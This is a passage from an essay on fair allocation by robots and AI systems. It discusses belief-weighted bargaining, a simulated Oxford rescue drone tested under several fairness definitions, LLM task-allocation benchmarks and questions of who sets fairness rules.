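where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that the person's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the robot did. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets all of it. If they had been only 60 percent sure, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, which gives back Harsanyi's fixed sum.

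The weights can change a lot over a long sequence. Suppose A thinks each day has an 80 percent chance of being hot and B thinks 40 percent. Every hot day doubles A's weight relative to B's, so three hot days in a row multiply it by eight. B's wishes then count for very little, even though his only mistake was predicting the weather badly.

The best argument that this is fair is that both people agreed to it, each knew what the other believed, and each expected to gain. Critch and Russell assume all of this, including that Alice and Bob have heard each other's reasons and still disagree. If they had not heard those reasons, the robot could profit from a misunderstanding that a short conversation would have cleared up.

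But whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined expected utility of 30, while splitting the cake gives 40. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken, and Mongin and Pivato's distinction gives us reason to discount that kind of unanimity. The bet also guarantees that someone gets nothing. And if one member of a family is a better forecaster than the others, a shared robot would gradually come to serve that person, who may already have been the best off.

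Critch and Russell also mention a practical worry that people may not uphold the deal after the bets have been settled. Bob, for example, has a strong reason to switch the robot off when he sees a red cake. A designer could avoid most of these problems by letting people's beliefs determine who waits, as with A and B, but not how much anyone gets in the end. This gives up some Pareto-optimality, but it seems worthwhile when the robot serves children or people who know less than the others.

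### A rescue robot in Oxford

In *Fair navigation planning* (2020), Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues tested what happens when a designer builds fairness into a planner. They simulated a drone that leaves a fire station in the centre of Oxford after a disaster, searches for people who need help and returns to recharge. They used census data for the number of people in each place and their age, ethnicity and gender. The city centre is crowded with students, so a thorough search around the fire station finds many people, but more than half are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15 percent of the city's population.

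Brandão and colleagues translated several theories of fairness into goals or limits for the drone:

- Demographic parity: the people found have the same mix of ages, or of another characteristic, as the city.
- Maximin: the least-visited area gets as many visits as possible, or the least-represented group makes up as large a share as possible of the people found.
- Minimum shares: every area or group gets at least a set amount.
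- Priority: each extra visit counts for less the more visits a place has had, for example by adding up square roots.
- Affirmative action: the people found match a mix that somebody has chosen.

The simulations covered parity and affirmative action. Under parity for age, 17 to 22 percent of the people the drone found on its best routes were aged 20 to 24. On one of these routes, it found slightly more people than in the thorough search because it also visited crowded areas where older people live. No route achieved perfect parity, and the drone found fewer people on the fairer routes.

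The simulation also supports looking ahead. Ordinary route planners need a score for each place that they can add up, so Brandão and colleagues tried scoring each small area by how far its mix of people differed from the city's. This is close to the stepwise rule, because an area full of older people scores badly by itself even though it would balance an area full of students. With this score, the drone's route was about twice as far from parity, though it found a similar number of people, around 33,000.

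The definitions conflicted in several ways. When required to find equal numbers of men and women, the drone found fewer of both than it did under parity. Fixing the mix of ethnicities left the ages and genders unbalanced. Parity for age can also conflict with the disaster medicine rule of helping the people most at risk first, since older people may need help soonest.

Maximin is flawed when it applies to each group's share of the people found, because it then ranks a route that finds ten men and ten women above one that finds 1,000 men and 900 women. The rule should apply to each group's chance of being found, so that it doesn't put equality ahead of rescuing people.

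Brandão and colleagues considered one trip at a time, although their imaginary drone makes several. It could search the centre on one trip and the suburbs on the next, so an imbalance in any one trip would matter less. But someone under a collapsed building may not survive until the next trip, so a rescue robot has much less opportunity than a hotel robot to correct an early imbalance.

### Language models as allocators

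Language models now make some allocation decisions. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and each task stood for a chance to work. Giving tasks to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, but spreading them out was more equal. The score was the return on the cost multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same.

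| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| One of the recipients with the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-5-High) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models, and a simple running-total rule beat them all. Most of the models favoured returns over equality. Their choices were also easy to change. Limiting the length of their answers made the choices less equal, and adding threats or temptations to the instructions made them more equal.

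The experiment was partly a test of memory. Each model was given only the last three turns and the current inequality score, so it couldn't total what each person had received, while the rule that beat the models used a full count. Newer models with a complete record might do much better. The experiment also can't show whether a model plans, because a robot that hands out equal tasks one at a time can reach near-perfect equality by keeping count.

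*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives designers a reason not to use a language model to judge whether people would accept a plan. The researchers asked models the same questions that 150 people had answered about their share of ten items divided among four people. The models' answers matched the corresponding person's between 55 and 67 percent of the time, and the most advanced models did no better than smaller ones. The models judged allocations more strictly than people did. Unlike a person, a model almost never agreed to a swap that helped someone else but left the model itself worse off.

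That last difference matters for a planner, because someone has to accept less tonight so that the worst-off person has more in the end. Han and colleagues asked only about single allocations, so people might judge a series of them differently. Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common answer, which would hide the guests who object.

### Who decides, and what they owe the person who waits

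If neither the planner nor a language model can settle what is fair, people have to. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of moral theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system before anyone uses it. These groups can want different things. A hotel owner may prefer a high average rating, while a guest with unusual tastes may want the lowest rating to be as high as possible.

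The choice of what a planner counts can matter more than how well it plans. In one of Kolker and colleagues' examples, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has an 84 percent chance of dying. If he steals, the expected number of deaths between the two of them is 0.5. Someone who cared only about deaths would choose stealing, but the planner also counts a duty not to steal, and it rates stealing as harder to defend than waiting.

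The people the robot serves have the strongest claim to choose the rule, because they bear its results. But the rule may also affect people other than the guests in the room. Nashed and colleagues point out that most formal models of fairness include only the people a decision is about and leave out others it affects, such as the children of someone being considered for parole.

The period over which fairness is judged should be fixed before anyone knows who will be ahead. If guests A and B choose it on Wednesday, the one who did badly on Monday will want to count Monday, and the other won't. For a hotel, check-in to check-out is an obvious period that favours nobody.

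The minimum share is harder to set, because each person knows best what he can't do without but could also block the plan by insisting on too much. If B insists on at least 8 every evening, the robot can serve only the second and third cups, and A can never get more than 5. A sensible compromise is for the hotel to set a modest minimum for everyone and raise it for a guest with a particular need, such as an allergy.

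People can't easily make these choices in the abstract. Brandão and colleagues recommend showing them simulated results, including how much of one goal they must give up for another, and revising the design when it has unexpected side effects. A rescue team might ask for fairness between age groups and only later discover that its drone favours rich neighbourhoods. Brandão and colleagues also warn that fairness needs personal data, and that a robot's movements can reveal such data to anyone who knows the rule it follows.

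Whoever runs the robot owes A an explanation before he drinks the third cup, while he can still object. He should know that he is getting 4 when another drink would give him 5, that the robot plans to serve him a drink worth 12 tomorrow, how likely it is to do so, and what will happen if it can't. An explanation that left out the risk of stopping early would get his agreement by misleading him.

If the robot does stop, A can ask whether the plan was reasonable when it began. Kolker and colleagues use a test of this kind, called hypothetical retrospection, which they take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner evaluates a decision as if each possible result had already happened. A bad result counts against the decision only if another choice would have avoided it and was less likely to go wrong in that way. If guests rarely leave early, the second cup was more likely than the third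 to leave the worst-off guest with less, so A has no complaint against the decision, but he does have one if the hotel knew that most guests leave after one night.

Even if the decision was reasonable, the hotel owes A something because he gave up part of his evening for a plan it chose. The manager should personally serve him the fourth cup or, if A has already left, take something off the bill.
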